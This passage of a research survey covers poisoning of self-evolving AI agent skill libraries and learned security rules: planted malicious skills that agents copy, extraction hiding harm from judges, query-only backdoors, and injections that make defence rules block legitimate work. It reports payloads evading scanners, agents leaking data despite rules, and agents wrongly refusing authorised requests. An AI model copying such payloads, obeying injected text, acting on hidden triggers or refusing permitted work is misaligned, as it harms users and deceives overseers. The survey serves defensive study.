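| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.457 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.44 | 1.035 | 1.19 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.496 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.871 | 0.50 |

All six predictions were above 1, but the infection grew with only two models. The least accurate prediction was for DeepSeek, which had the third-highest prediction but the steepest fall in infection.

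Part of the gap comes from how the team measured growth. The observed figure tracks the share of tasks that produce a malicious skill, which cannot exceed 100%. Starting from 34.6%, Qwen's rate could have grown by a factor of at most 1.24 per round, whatever its true ρ. This ceiling doesn't explain why some models' rates fell.

The larger problem was the estimate of *q*. The team made it by placing each infected skill alone in the original library and counting how many tasks would retrieve it. In the actual run, many new skills competed for the same five places. DeepSeek's infected skills averaged 12.3 retrievals when tested alone and none in the actual run. The team has not established which entries displaced them.

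The formula is more useful to operators for choosing defences than for forecasting. The spread stops if any one of the three factors falls to zero, but an estimate made while the library is stable can be too high or too low once the library starts to change.

### Why checks on submitted code miss the copies

Most registries inspect what people submit. A defence that inspects only these submissions can keep some of an attacker's skills out of the library. But Wu and colleagues prove that once a planted skill has reached the agent, such a defence can't affect how likely the agent is to copy it, because the copy is a new file that the defence never examines.

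The team tested a blocklist containing the names of all the planted skills and their helper functions, which is more than a real defender would know. It caught none of the 275 malicious skills that the six models wrote, because the agents had chosen new names.

Scanning the agent's own skills avoids this limit, but the scanners the team tried were unreliable. Bandit, which searches Python code for risky constructs, flagged 85% of the malicious copies, but a one-line change to the payload cut that to 7%. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, caught 2%. Prompt Guard, a Meta model that detects prompt injection, caught 11% and wrongly flagged 43% of the agents' clean skills. These results apply only to the detectors tested, and another might work well.

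The timing of a scan also matters. The team wrote a filter for this specific payload and ran it whenever the agent saved a skill. The filter kept every copy out of the library, so the payload could not spread. But the agent ran each new skill before saving it, and on 49 of the 153 tasks the payload had already sent its data by the time the filter ran. A filter that protects later agents may therefore not protect the first one. The same problem arises with a new checker if the agent that wrote it relies on it before anyone has examined it.

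### An instruction at reading time

The first of the team's two defences lowers *c*, the copying rate, by adding a short warning to the agent's instructions. The warning states that parts of retrieved code may be falsely presented as compulsory, and that the agent should write only what the task needs.

The warning cut the rate to 1.8% or less for all six models on both SWE-bench Verified and a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. No model completed significantly fewer tasks, and the warning still worked when the team disguised the copying cue in several ways. The team did not test an attacker who knows the warning's exact text and designs a cue to defeat it.

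The warning has to be specific. When the team replaced it with general advice to be careful, DeepSeek's rate was still about 30%. The defence works because the defender knows what the attacker's cue looks like and can describe it.

### A signed quarantine at writing time

The second defence lowers *q*, the number of retrievals, to almost zero by dividing the library in two. The retrieval system searches only the part whose entries a curator (a trusted reviewer) has signed. Everything the agent writes goes into the other part, the quarantine, where no agent can retrieve it.

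The signature covers the whole entry, including its name, description and code. An agent might try to reuse a valid signature by copying a signed skill exactly. To prevent this, the curator also records which specific stored objects may be retrieved, in a log that nobody can alter afterwards.

Wu and colleagues prove that under this arrangement an agent-written skill reaches a later task only if someone forges a signature, which is practically impossible with a sound signature scheme. The result holds for any model and any copying cue. It assumes that the agent can't obtain the curator's key or persuade the curator to sign, and that quarantined code doesn't reach the model by another route, such as an error message or a summary of past work.

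The guarantee covers only the spread of malicious skills. If the curator signs one by mistake, agents will retrieve and copy it for as long as it stays in the library, and each copy can still do harm when the agent first runs it. But the copies can't produce more copies, so removing the original stops the copying.

Quarantine prevents the agent from learning from its own work, which is the reason for having a skill library. In practice a curator would review the quarantined skills and release the good ones. The proof no longer applies to the released skills, so their safety depends on how often the curator makes a mistake. The team reports no measurements of how a working quarantine would affect task success or how much reviewing time it would need. Quarantine is presumably less of a drawback for constraint code than for tools, since a deployment needs far fewer checkers and has less reason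 to add one after every task.

Zep, a company that makes memory software for agents, has a partial version of this gate. It keeps each group's skills in a separate namespace. According to *Learning by Doing* (2026), when a person publishes a skill to another namespace, agents there can't find it until that namespace's admission policy accepts it. Within a namespace, however, Zep can admit an agent's new skills after automatic checks alone, unless the owner requires human approval for skills that use certain tools. This would slow the spread of malicious code between groups, but an agent could still copy it from its own earlier work.

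In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a less strict system, SafeEvolve, on skills that were mostly written procedures. When an agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them. At retrieval, the system ranks skills by usefulness and risk. The share of later tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill fell from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the share that ended in harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent could still use its own skills, though the edits sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed. Unlike the quarantine, SafeEvolve still admits a skill when it can't find a safer version, which may be one reason some harm remained.

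### How far the results apply to constraint code

Some systems already keep constraints in stores of this kind. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives guardrails from failed runs of coding agents and saves them as small skills, which an agent loads before it uses its tools. GuardAgent (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is more similar to the set-up in EvoMal. It is designed to check other agents' actions, such as a request for a patient's laboratory results by a hospital administrator who is not allowed to see them. It retrieves similar past cases from its memory, including the code used to decide them, and a language model uses these as examples when it writes code for the new case. A planted case in that memory would be in the same position as a planted skill in EvoMal.

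Wu and colleagues did not test such a system, and their figures do not transfer directly. They asked the agent to write a reusable tool for every task, which gave it 153 opportunities to copy malicious code, whereas a team might need a new checker only when it adds a new tool. The more relevant figure is therefore the copying rate once the agent has retrieved a planted skill, which was about 26% to 53%.

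How the agents saw the skills also matters. The agents in EvoMal could not call a stored checker directly. An agent that can do so does not need to write a copy, but a malicious checker then takes effect immediately. STITCH would pass on a flawed component through direct calls, while HarnessFlow's agent would copy the component, including its flaw, into the new harness.

Agents could retrieve planted code more often from a library of checkers, which is likely to be small and to contain entries that do similar jobs. When Wu and colleagues cut the number of harmless skills from 232 to 64, DeepSeek's rate rose from 41.8% to 60.1%, because the planted skills had less competition.

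The greatest difference is that EvoMal's payload is extra code unrelated to the task, while a flaw in a checker may be just a missing condition. EvoMal's payload also needs a cue to be copied often. With a missing condition, there is no suspicious code for the agent to notice and no cue for a warning to describe.

The best evidence on missing conditions comes from Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They removed code from real C and C++ projects at places where a known memory error could occur, and asked coding agents to fill the gap. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safeguard, such as a check that an index stays within bounds, and one where that code lacked it. A bounds check resembles a small constraint because it determines whether an operation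 may go ahead, though it governs a program's data and not an agent's actions.

All five models wrote less secure code when the nearby example lacked the safeguard. The share of attempts that compiled and withstood a known exploit fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are much stronger than the models in EvoMal, were also affected. No attacker was involved, and the agents did not have to follow the example.

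Warnings helped less than they did against EvoMal. A gap of 11 to 32 points remained whether the instructions told the agents not to copy bugs from existing code or simply to follow good security practice. In a separate test with web applications, the warning about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of good examples. The agents seem to have relied less on all the surrounding code, not just the unsafe parts.

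*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) found a similar limit when an attacker plants flawed examples for a model to retrieve. Three small open models reproduced the chosen flaw in 80% to 93% of cases, and in 40% to 71% when the system also gave them security guidance. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's agents. But together with Sun and colleagues' findings, these results suggest that the near-perfect protection in EvoMal depended on having a cue to warn about.

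Sun and colleagues also measured different kinds of flaw separately in their web application test, where agents wrote new applications beside finished ones that they didn't need to consult. A missing check on which files a request may read was among the flaws that spread most. Faulty permission checks, which are closer to most constraint code, were not among the three kinds that increased most. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 points on average, a much smaller effect than in the C and C++ projects. Agents evidently copy more when they have to read the existing code to do the job, as they do when extending a set of checkers.

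Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own flawed C and C++ code for bugs, and on average the models found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. They rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A separate review after writing might therefore catch many copied omissions that a warning beforehand does not prevent, although it would still have missed roughly three in ten in these tests.

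## Experiments in which poisoned experience becomes a trusted skill

The attacker in EvoMal had to publish skills where the agent would read them. Some systems accept no outside skills and write their own from records of past work. Five experiments published between August and October 2026 suggest that an attacker who can influence those records can still get harmful skills into the library. The skills in these experiments were procedures for ordinary tasks, such as payments and spreadsheets, and many were written instructions without code. None was a checker, though one experiment included an instruction to switch off security checks.

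### From record to skill

*SkillJack*, by Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes the process in four stages. The system first loads a record of a user's request, the agent's actions and their results. In the transform stage, a language model called the extractor condenses the record into a skill with a name, a description and some code or instructions. The system then persists the skill by saving it in the library. When a new task arrives, a router selects the skills that seem to fit and gives them to the agent.

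The attacker needs no access to the library, because the extractor writes to it. The attacker only has to get a suitable record into the first stage, and records come from sources such as other users' sessions, shared datasets and web pages that the agent read while working. The record describes a single task, but the skill extracted from it is an instruction that agents will follow on later tasks.

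In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe three conditions an attack must meet. The system must include the record in the material it learns from, the extractor must conclude that the harmful step helped the task succeed, and the step must survive into the skill's final text. They consider the second condition the main obstacle. When they inserted a harmful step into otherwise clean records, it reached the skill in 8 of 25 runs, compared with all 25 when the records presented the step as the reason for success.

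### What extraction hides

*SkillJack* created 150 records in the format of AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps. In 65 records, the agent did something harmful, such as sending a user's data to an outsider, but the record described it as routine work, such as a backup. Another 65 paired records described the same kinds of action in openly malicious words, and the remaining 20 were clean. All 150 went to two systems that write skills, SkillX and Anything2Skill. DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted the skills and also judged whether each record or skill was malicious.

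The judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX extracted from them. For Anything2Skill, it flagged 100% of the records and 44.4% of the skills. A simpler detector that searches for risky phrases flagged 44.6% of the disguised records and 11.0% of the SkillX skills.

The SkillX percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts records and the second counts skills. SkillX produced 264 skills from the 65 records, or about four each, and part of a harmful procedure can be harmless by itself. From a record in which the agent emailed a user's song library to an outside address, SkillX made one skill that retrieves the songs and another that emails them. A judge may be right to pass the first skill. If the flags fell on skills independently, about 38% of the records would have at least one flagged skill. That is still far below 98.5%, so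 extraction does seem to hide much of the harm, but less than the two percentages suggest. Splitting a procedure into several skills also makes the harm harder to notice for a reviewer who sees one skill at a time.

Names and descriptions made the disguised skills even harder to detect. In a sample of 30 disguised SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the code and 10.0% when it saw the complete skill. The extractor writes the names and descriptions, so it provides the innocent explanation that misleads the judge.

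The change in wording also defeated a monitor that blocks an agent's actions when they match a list of risky phrases. The team had written the monitor's 16 patterns for SkillX. Anything2Skill describes the same actions in more neutral language, so harmful skills still took effect on 85.0% of 20 test tasks with the monitor running. The team then added 38 patterns based on the wording that had got through, which reduced the rate to 20.0%. Harmful skills that use other wording might get through more often.

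Anything2Skill extracted skills from 27 of the 65 disguised records but from none of the openly malicious ones. The team did not establish why, but hypothesizes that an extractor that searches for reusable procedures tends to keep steps that fit a plausible task and drop steps described as an attack. SkillX extracted skills from both kinds of record, so not every extractor behaves this way. Even where this filtering works, it offers little protection, because the attacker chooses how to describe the action.

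These figures come from the mode in which Anything2Skill reads a record as a document. When it read records as conversations, it extracted skills from only seven disguised records and one openly malicious one. This is because the conversation mode learns only from what the user wrote, and the harmful actions were in the agent's part of the record. Learning only from the user's words could be a useful defence against forged agent actions, but it would not stop an attacker who is the user.

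### Genuine records without their conditions

A record with no harmful content can still produce a harmful skill. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used only records of tasks the agent had completed correctly. They chose records where a certain procedure had helped and added notes explaining how it contributed to the success. The extractor then wrote a skill that recommended the procedure but left out the conditions under which it was right.

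One example concerns pandas, a Python library for handling tables. When a program selects some rows from a table, the rows keep their original numbers unless the program renumbers them. In the chosen records, the task required new numbers. The resulting skill was an instruction to renumber after any filtering, grouping or selection. On a later task that required the original numbers, the agent followed the skill and returned a wrong table, although it had solved the same task correctly without the skill.

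The attack succeeds if the skill causes the agent to use the procedure in any situation where the procedure is incorrect. An honest mistake in summarising would look the same. As with Roesner and Kohno's HTTPS benchmark, a reviewer who checks every record for errors will find none.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, with three kinds of task. They counted an attack as successful when a previously correct answer became wrong and showed signs of the target procedure. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate ranged from 17.9% to 95.7%. It was highest on a test of whether two similarly worded sentences have the same meaning, where the skill taught the agent to rely on shared words. Accuracy on that test fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. With GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the success rate ranged from 17.2% to 52.3%. The team excluded types of question to which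 the procedure was irrelevant, so the attack would do less harm across an ordinary mix of work.

The attack can depend heavily on the added notes, and not only on genuine successes. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, AutoSkill's accuracy was 24% under the full attack and 96% under the same attack without the notes. On the pandas tasks, removing the notes made almost no difference. An operator could therefore weaken some of these attacks by refusing notes from whoever supplies the records.

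The same loss of conditions would be serious in constraint code. Suppose an agent correctly skipped a second approval for several refunds because the bank had already confirmed them. A checker written by an agent from those records might drop the second approval for all refunds. The records would all be accurate, and tests built from the same cases would pass.

### How much the attacker must control

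The attacker with the least access is an ordinary user who can only send requests. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) showed that such a user can plant a backdoor. The attack requests combined a normal task with examples from which the agent could infer a hidden rule to perform an extra action only when a certain marker is present. The agent stated the rule, followed it and finished the task, and all of this went into the record. Because the same rule recurred across different tasks, the extractor treated it as a general lesson. The extra action was harmless, such as adding a line of text or filling in a spreadsheet cell.

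The team tested this trajectory backdoor attack on Trace2Skill and another system, SkillOpt, with question-answering, office document and spreadsheet tasks. Each system learned from 40 records, half of them with the marker, and was then tested on new tasks that did not mention the rule. With a Qwen3-VL model, the agent both completed the task correctly and performed the hidden action on 45.6% of marked tasks with SkillOpt and 51.1% with Trace2Skill. Writing the rule directly into a skill achieved 51.7%, so access to the library would have helped the attacker little.

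The main limit on the attack success rate was the agent's ability to complete the tasks. It completed 50.0% of the marked tasks correctly with SkillOpt and 52.2% with Trace2Skill, so it performed the hidden action on about 91% and 98% of those it got right. GPT-5.5 completed more tasks, and its attack success rate was about 70% on both systems. In most tests, accuracy was no lower on marked tasks than on unmarked ones, so a gate that measures task success would provide no reason to reject the skill.

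A skill of this kind has the same structure as a backdoored checker. The skill is a document, so a reviewer could read the rule, but might well assume that an instruction to add an audit line to archived files is company policy.

Chen and colleagues gave the attacker slightly more control. Their attacker was a user of a shared system who could rewrite the records of their own sessions before contributing them, but couldn't see or change anyone else's. Three of the 30 records in each batch came from the attacker. The harmful behavior appeared in the new skill in 546 of 600 runs on SkillClaw, which merges many users' sessions into common skills, and in 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill. In a smaller test, it appeared in 5 of 25 runs when one record in 30 was poisoned, and in 21 of 25 when two were. The researchers examined only the text of the skill, and they ran SkillClaw with its optional quality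 checks off.

One of the four behaviors in this experiment was an instruction to disable security checks before publishing a result, which is the closest any of the five experiments comes to an attack on constraints. The instruction reached the skill in 146 of 150 runs on SkillClaw, the highest rate of the four behaviors, but in only 28 of 150 on Trace2Skill, the lowest. Trace2Skill was learning from failed tasks, and its extractor looked for missing steps that would have prevented the failure. Disabling a check seldom looked like such a step in spreadsheet work. It might look like one if the check itself had blocked the task, which will often happen to an agent that revises its own constraints.

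In *EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies an entire conversation, including the agent's side. The user makes a harmful request, receives a scripted reply that fulfils it, praises the reply and asks the agent to save it as a skill. The team wrote 800 of these conversations, on subjects such as cybercrime and invasion of privacy. In the simplest version of the attack, AutoSkill stored a working harmful skill in 18.8% of cases on the first attempt and in 51.6% within four attempts, with an automated attacker rewriting the conversation after each failure.

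The team then asked 800 innocent-sounding questions related to the stored skills. The share of harmful answers rose from 6.5% to 19.2% with AutoSkill, from 5.5% to 32.5% with Voyager and from 8.8% to 15.2% with ExpeL. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and the team had selected questions that closely matched the skills. When GPT-5.4 served as both attacker and target, the agent gave harmful answers to 6.5% of the questions.

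ExpeL's refusals also rose, from 16.2% to 51.0% of questions. Bad experience can therefore make an agent too strict as well as too permissive. The equivalent in a checker would be more false refusals.

The table sets out what each attacker controlled.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Attacker's share of the records | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Requests to the agent | 20 of 40 | Hidden action on marked tasks |
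| Chen and colleagues | Records of the attacker's own sessions | 3 of 30 | Harmful text in the skill |
| Kim and colleagues | Whole conversations, including the agent's replies | One conversation at a time | Harmful answers |
| *SkillJack* | Whole records | 130 of 150 | Selection of a skill that detectors flag |
| Zhang and colleagues | Choice of genuine records, and notes on them | All 15 | Wrong answers |

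The first two attacks are the most realistic for a service that learns from many customers, because every customer has roughly the access these attacks require. The others require a way to import records or conversations from outside. If a system keeps a separate library for each user, an attacker would have to take over the victim's account or reach the records through content the victim's agent reads.

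The number of records needed is uncertain. Luo and colleagues still achieved 39.4% on SkillOpt when only five of the 40 records carried the marker. When Zhang and colleagues used five records instead of 15, their highest success rate fell from 95.7% to 23.5%. They also retested two of the other attacks, trying each one nine times on each of two systems. The method from *SkillJack* produced the complete target behavior in three of 18 attempts. The method of Chen and colleagues never produced it, although it had often worked in Chen and colleagues' own experiment on Trace2Skill, one of the two systems. Nine attempts per system is a small sample, but the gap suggests that the published rates depend heavily on the set-up.

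Since repetition helps the attacker, a system could check which users produced a pattern before learning from it. Chen and colleagues tried requiring support from at least three users whose records are not too similar. This check blocked all 25 poisoned skills that came from a single source and accepted the one legitimate skill they tried. An attacker with several accounts and more varied records might still get past it.

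### From the library to later tasks

A harmful skill does nothing until a router selects it. *SkillJack* tested this with SkillX, and the router chose a skill that counted as a violation on 56.2% of 32 tasks related to the attacks and on three of 15 unrelated tasks. For Anything2Skill, the rate was 89.2% on 65 targeted tasks. But 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library came from poisoned records, as did all 30 in the Anything2Skill library, so the router there had no clean skill to choose. The rates would probably be much lower for a library with a few bad skills among many good ones.

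These rates also don't measure actual harm. A task counted as a violation if the phrase detector and the model judge, used together, classified the selected skill as harmful, so a dangerous skill that both missed was not counted. In a small additional check, the agent wrote code with dangerous calls on three of four poisoned tasks, but the team did not run the code against live services.

To test whether deleting the poisoned records helps, the team ran 25 targeted tasks under three conditions. Violations occurred in 17 tasks when a poisoned record was placed directly in the agent's context, in 10 when the agent had the skills instead, and in 8 when the team had deleted the records but left the skills in place. The reported persistence of 80.0% is the ratio of 8 to 10, so it is a rough figure. Since the deletion did not change the skill library, the small drop may only reflect variation in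 the router's choices. Poisoned skills thus caused fewer violations than poisoned records in this test, but they continued to cause violations after the records were deleted.

Removing only some of the skills may also increase violations. On 15 tasks with SkillX, the phrase monitor alone stopped every violation. When the team also had a model review the skills and remove those it flagged, there were two violations. The team suspects that the router replaced the removed skills with others whose actions the monitor did not recognise, but a difference of two tasks could be chance.

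Further learning does not necessarily remove a bad skill either. Luo and colleagues updated their backdoored skills up to five times with clean records, and the hidden action still succeeded on 42.2% to 46.7% of marked tasks, with no downward trend. The rule probably survives because it has no effect on tasks without the marker, so nothing in the clean records leads the extractor to delete it.

A cleanup that deletes both the original records and the skill may still be incomplete. Chen and colleagues point out that agents using a poisoned skill produce new records that repeat its behavior. A later round of extraction could treat those records as independent support and recreate the skill, though the researchers did not test this. An operator would therefore need to find both the records the skill came from and those that agents produced while using it.

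## Experiments on security rules learned from attacks

Learned security rules come from a similar process that uses records of successful attacks. Experiments on these rules are the closest direct evidence on reused constraints, because each stored rule is itself a limit on what agents may do. However, the rules are text that the harness places in a model's prompt, not executable code, so they work only as far as the model follows them.

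### How Self-Evolving Defense writes a rule

The main example is Self-Evolving Defense (SED), from the paper of the same name by Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026). SED leaves the agent's model unchanged and adds to a library of rules each time an attack succeeds.

When the agent finishes a task, a language model called the judge reads the full record of the user's request, the agent's actions and its tool results. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, it describes the failure and quotes the evidence. Another model call, the synthesizer, then writes up to three rules that would have prevented the failure. SED stores nothing from runs that the judge considers harmless.

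Besides a name and a short description, each rule has four parts:

- The *scope* defines the situations in which the rule applies.
- The *detection conditions* list the signs of a violation.
- The *response* lists the actions the agent should take.
- The *harm note* records how the original failure happened.

One rule in the library concerns "Developer Mode", a role-play in which the user tells the model to pretend it has no restrictions. The detection conditions include a persona with no content policy and a request the model would normally refuse. Under the rule, the model should reject the role-play but still do any harmless task in it. SED retrieved this rule 303 times during the tests.

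SED arranges its rules in a tree. When a new rule resembles an old one, a component called the organizer can merge the two or group them under a more general parent rule that also applies to cases neither covers. Before each task, SED compares the user's request with the text of the rules and selects up to three close matches, along with their parents. It adds them to the system prompt as mandatory security rules, with a reminder that each applies only within its scope.

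### Benefits and costs

Le and colleagues tested SED on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday work, such as banking and team chat, while some of the content they read contains injected instructions. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SED reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 49.0% to 0.42%. The best of four competing defences reduced it to 3.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 89.69% of its tasks both with and without SED. During attacks, it completed 87.9% with SED and 44.4% without.

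The AgentDojo figures may not fully carry over to a real deployment. Le and colleagues describe a judge that never sees the benchmark's attack labels. But Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, report that SED's released code for the AgentDojo experiments uses the benchmark's own security checker to decide which runs to learn from. If the published results came from that code, SED was learning from correct labels that no company would have. Noor and Jiang replaced the checker with SED's judge in their own experiments.

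Some of Le and colleagues' other tests show that the rules can make an agent too cautious. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart. After SED had learned 14 rules from the harmful half, the team froze the library and tested an agent on the harmless half. The agent refused 5.1% of those tasks, compared with none without the rules, and its average score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score was even lower, at 63.1%. Some of these tasks included a step that looks harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked runs of these tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar harmless tasks.

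An agent can also become less useful without refusing. In one test, a user asked the agent to handle the requests in recent emails. One email asked for routine updates to sales records, and another contained an injected instruction to delete two potential deals worth $223,000 in total. The undefended agent did everything the emails asked, including the deletions. With SED, the agent deleted nothing, but it also stopped to ask whether it should make the routine updates.

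Because the rules are only text, an agent may also fail to follow them. In another test, the agent leaked a customer's feedback details to an outside address even though SED had given it a relevant rule. A checker in the harness would have blocked such a message whenever its conditions were met.

### From one injected message to a wrongful refusal

Noor and Jiang found that an attacker can use SED's normal learning process to make an agent refuse legitimate work. The attacker only has to leave text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the rule library.

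The example takes place in AgentDojo's simulation of the workplace chat service Slack. During an ordinary task, the agent follows a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly marks the run as harmful, because the user never asked for this. The agent should learn not to change a channel's membership because of instructions in untrusted content. But the synthesizer may write a broader rule that treats adding anyone to a channel as unsafe. When an authorised user later asks the agent to add a colleague, the request resembles the rule, so SED retrieves the rule and the agent refuses.

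To measure the effect, Noor and Jiang compared ten runs that included one poisoned episode with ten that did not. The agent used Nemotron-lightning-3.5, a 30-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as judge and synthesizer. The clean runs also had some learned rules, which came from an ordinary injection unrelated to membership. After the learning stage, the team froze each library and gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people.

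The agent completed all 50 of these tasks in the clean runs and 18 in the poisoned runs, failing at least one in every poisoned run. It still completed all of its unrelated tasks, presumably because SED retrieves the rule only for requests that resemble it.

After poisoning, the rules still protected the agent against injections, which failed in all 60 attempts. Without rules, the same injection had succeeded on all six tasks that Noor and Jiang used to deliver it. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 failures put the true success rate below about 5%, though the real bound is weaker because each run used the same six tasks.

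The size of the effect is uncertain. The agent completed 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first batch of runs and 52% in a second batch of ten, though every run in both batches failed at least one of them. Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in the service that ran the models.

One poisoned episode was enough to create the rule, and further episodes did not broaden it. As harmless tasks accumulated, success on the legitimate tasks recovered to between 60% and 65%, but the rule stayed in the library and the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

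Unlike most of the skill poisoning described earlier, this attack works even though the record is accurate, the judge is right and the rule blocks the attack it came from. The attacker also benefits twice, since the outsider joins the private channel before SED learns anything.

### Where the attack fails

SED learns nothing from an injection that the agent ignores. Noor and Jiang tested two injections, one to add a user in Slack and one to add a payee in a banking app, eight times each on every model. Nemotron followed them in 15 of 16 attempts and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 13. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, two newer models, never followed either. Noor and Jiang did not run this test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but it resisted all 16 injections in a separate banking test.

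These results suggest that the attack mainly threatens weaker models, although a more persuasive injection might work on stronger ones. Sharing a library between models could also remove the protection a strong model provides. If a company used a cheap model for some tasks and a better one for others, an attacker could use the cheap model to add a malicious rule to the library, and both models would then retrieve it. Noor and Jiang did not test this.

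They did try to corrupt SED more directly, in five ways, and none worked:

- They tried to get the attacker's own instructions copied into a rule, but the synthesizer described the attack in general terms instead.
- They filled the library with extra entries to crowd out a useful rule. SED selects rules by relevance, so the useful one still ranked highly.
- They added related rules in the hope that the organizer would combine them into an unsafe one, but it kept or strengthened the protection.
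- They put false reports of harmful actions, such as forged audit logs, into tool results. The judge looked at what the agent had done and was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They split a harmful act into steps that each looked harmless. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

The results suggest that it is harder to make SED learn a rule that permits attacks than one that forbids too much, but the tests of the judge were small, and all five attacks used the same model for SED's learning components.

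### Why the rules come out too broad

Over-broad rules can arise without an attacker. In Noor and Jiang's tests, the judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful, including adding an internal colleague and summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. SED can then learn a rule from the mistake just as it would from an attack. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning, but they did not measure how often it happens.

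The synthesizer receives only failures, because SED discards harmless runs, and this is probably part of the cause. It is instructed to write specific rules that would have prevented those failures, and a ban on all membership changes would have prevented this one. Nothing in the record shows that people also add colleagues to channels for good reasons.

Research on agents that learn ordinary tasks supports this explanation. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack called obsessive experience poisoning. The attacker sends the agent cases in which an unusual method is correct and adds a plausible account of the disaster that would follow if the agent didn't use it. The agent then turns the method into a general rule.

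In one example, the attacker describes a flight booked into a hurricane and a cabin booked in a blizzard, both without a weather check. From these, the agent derives a rule that it must check the forecast before any travel booking. When a user later asks for an immediate flight to an indoor business meeting, the agent looks up the weather first. This error is mild, and some travellers would welcome the check, but the extra calls add delay and expense. On tool-use tasks, agents using GPT-4o went from 1.18 to 2.87 steps per task.

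The damage was greater where the rule led to wrong answers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 91.4% to 40.3% with GPT-4o, and from 98.9% to 28.6% with the stronger GPT-5.4 running in the agent system OpenClaw. The threat of disaster accounted for most of the effect. Without it, the attack succeeded on 14.6% of the mathematics problems instead of 59.1%. Security rules may be especially prone to this, since the synthesizer always learns from an event that the judge has labeled harmful.

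Wang and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned cases in each batch that the agent learned from. A small share had little effect, because the agent could see from the ordinary cases that the method did not always apply. SED's synthesizer has no ordinary cases to correct it, which may explain why Noor and Jiang needed only one episode.

Searching for malicious content is a poor defence against over-broad rules. Wang and colleagues had a language model check the attacker's cases and the stored memories for harmful or false content. This check cut the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%, but their own attack still succeeded on 40.3% of the mathematics problems. An over-broad security rule would be even harder to catch this way, because its stated purpose is to prevent harm.

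### Storing the exception with the rule

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent excessive refusals by pairing the conditions for blocking a request, in every entry of the system's memory, with a description of similar requests that should be allowed. For example, one entry covers requests for weapons information presented as fiction or research. It blocks those that seek operational detail and allows discussion of defensive safety measures.

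Membrane also enforces its decisions more strictly than SED. A separate guard model reads the request and the relevant entries, then decides whether the agent may start the task. The entries are still text, but the agent can't ignore the guard's decision. However, the guard checks only the incoming request, so it would not catch an instruction hidden in content the agent reads later.

Membrane refused 7% to 14% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, depending on the type of attack it was tested against, while the four competing defences refused 28% to 85%. The paired conditions accounted for much of the difference. Without them, Membrane's average refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, but the share of harmful tasks it let through fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. Against one persuasion-based attack, the full system let through 53.2% of harmful tasks.

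Choi and colleagues then poisoned the memory. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the guard refuse harmless requests by controlling the feedback it learned from. False refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4% at a poisoning rate of 20%, and to 32.1% when the attacker could write entries directly into the memory. In another experiment, the attacker tried to get harmful requests accepted. The success rate was 2.1% before poisoning and never exceeded 2.5% afterwards, even with direct write access.

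This matches SED, where attackers also found it easier to add restrictions than to remove them. But Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the guard's prompt and writes false exceptions to exploit it. Storing exceptions in memory gives attackers a new kind of entry to forge, and a false exception would work much like a backdoor in a checker.

Membrane can also give less weight to entries that nobody has vetted. Cutting their retrieval weight to a tenth stopped the guard from retrieving any of the poisoned entries and returned false refusals to 10.8%. This would presumably also delay genuine new lessons until someone approved them. It would help against Noor and Jiang's attack only if SED treated its own new rules as unvetted.

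### Two repairs for SED

For their first repair, Noor and Jiang borrowed an idea from Membrane and gave SED's synthesizer both the harmful record and a matched benign example, which is a legitimate request similar to the attack. Someone has to choose this example by hand.

Their other repair is a breadth test, an admission gate that runs before SED saves a new rule:

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind that the rule might block, such as adding one person, adding several or inviting an outsider. It sees the rule and the attack but not the tasks used for evaluation.
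2. A fixed check looks for rules that restrict such actions without considering who asked for them. A model also predicts whether the rule would block any of the eight requests. The rule counts as too broad if it fails either check.
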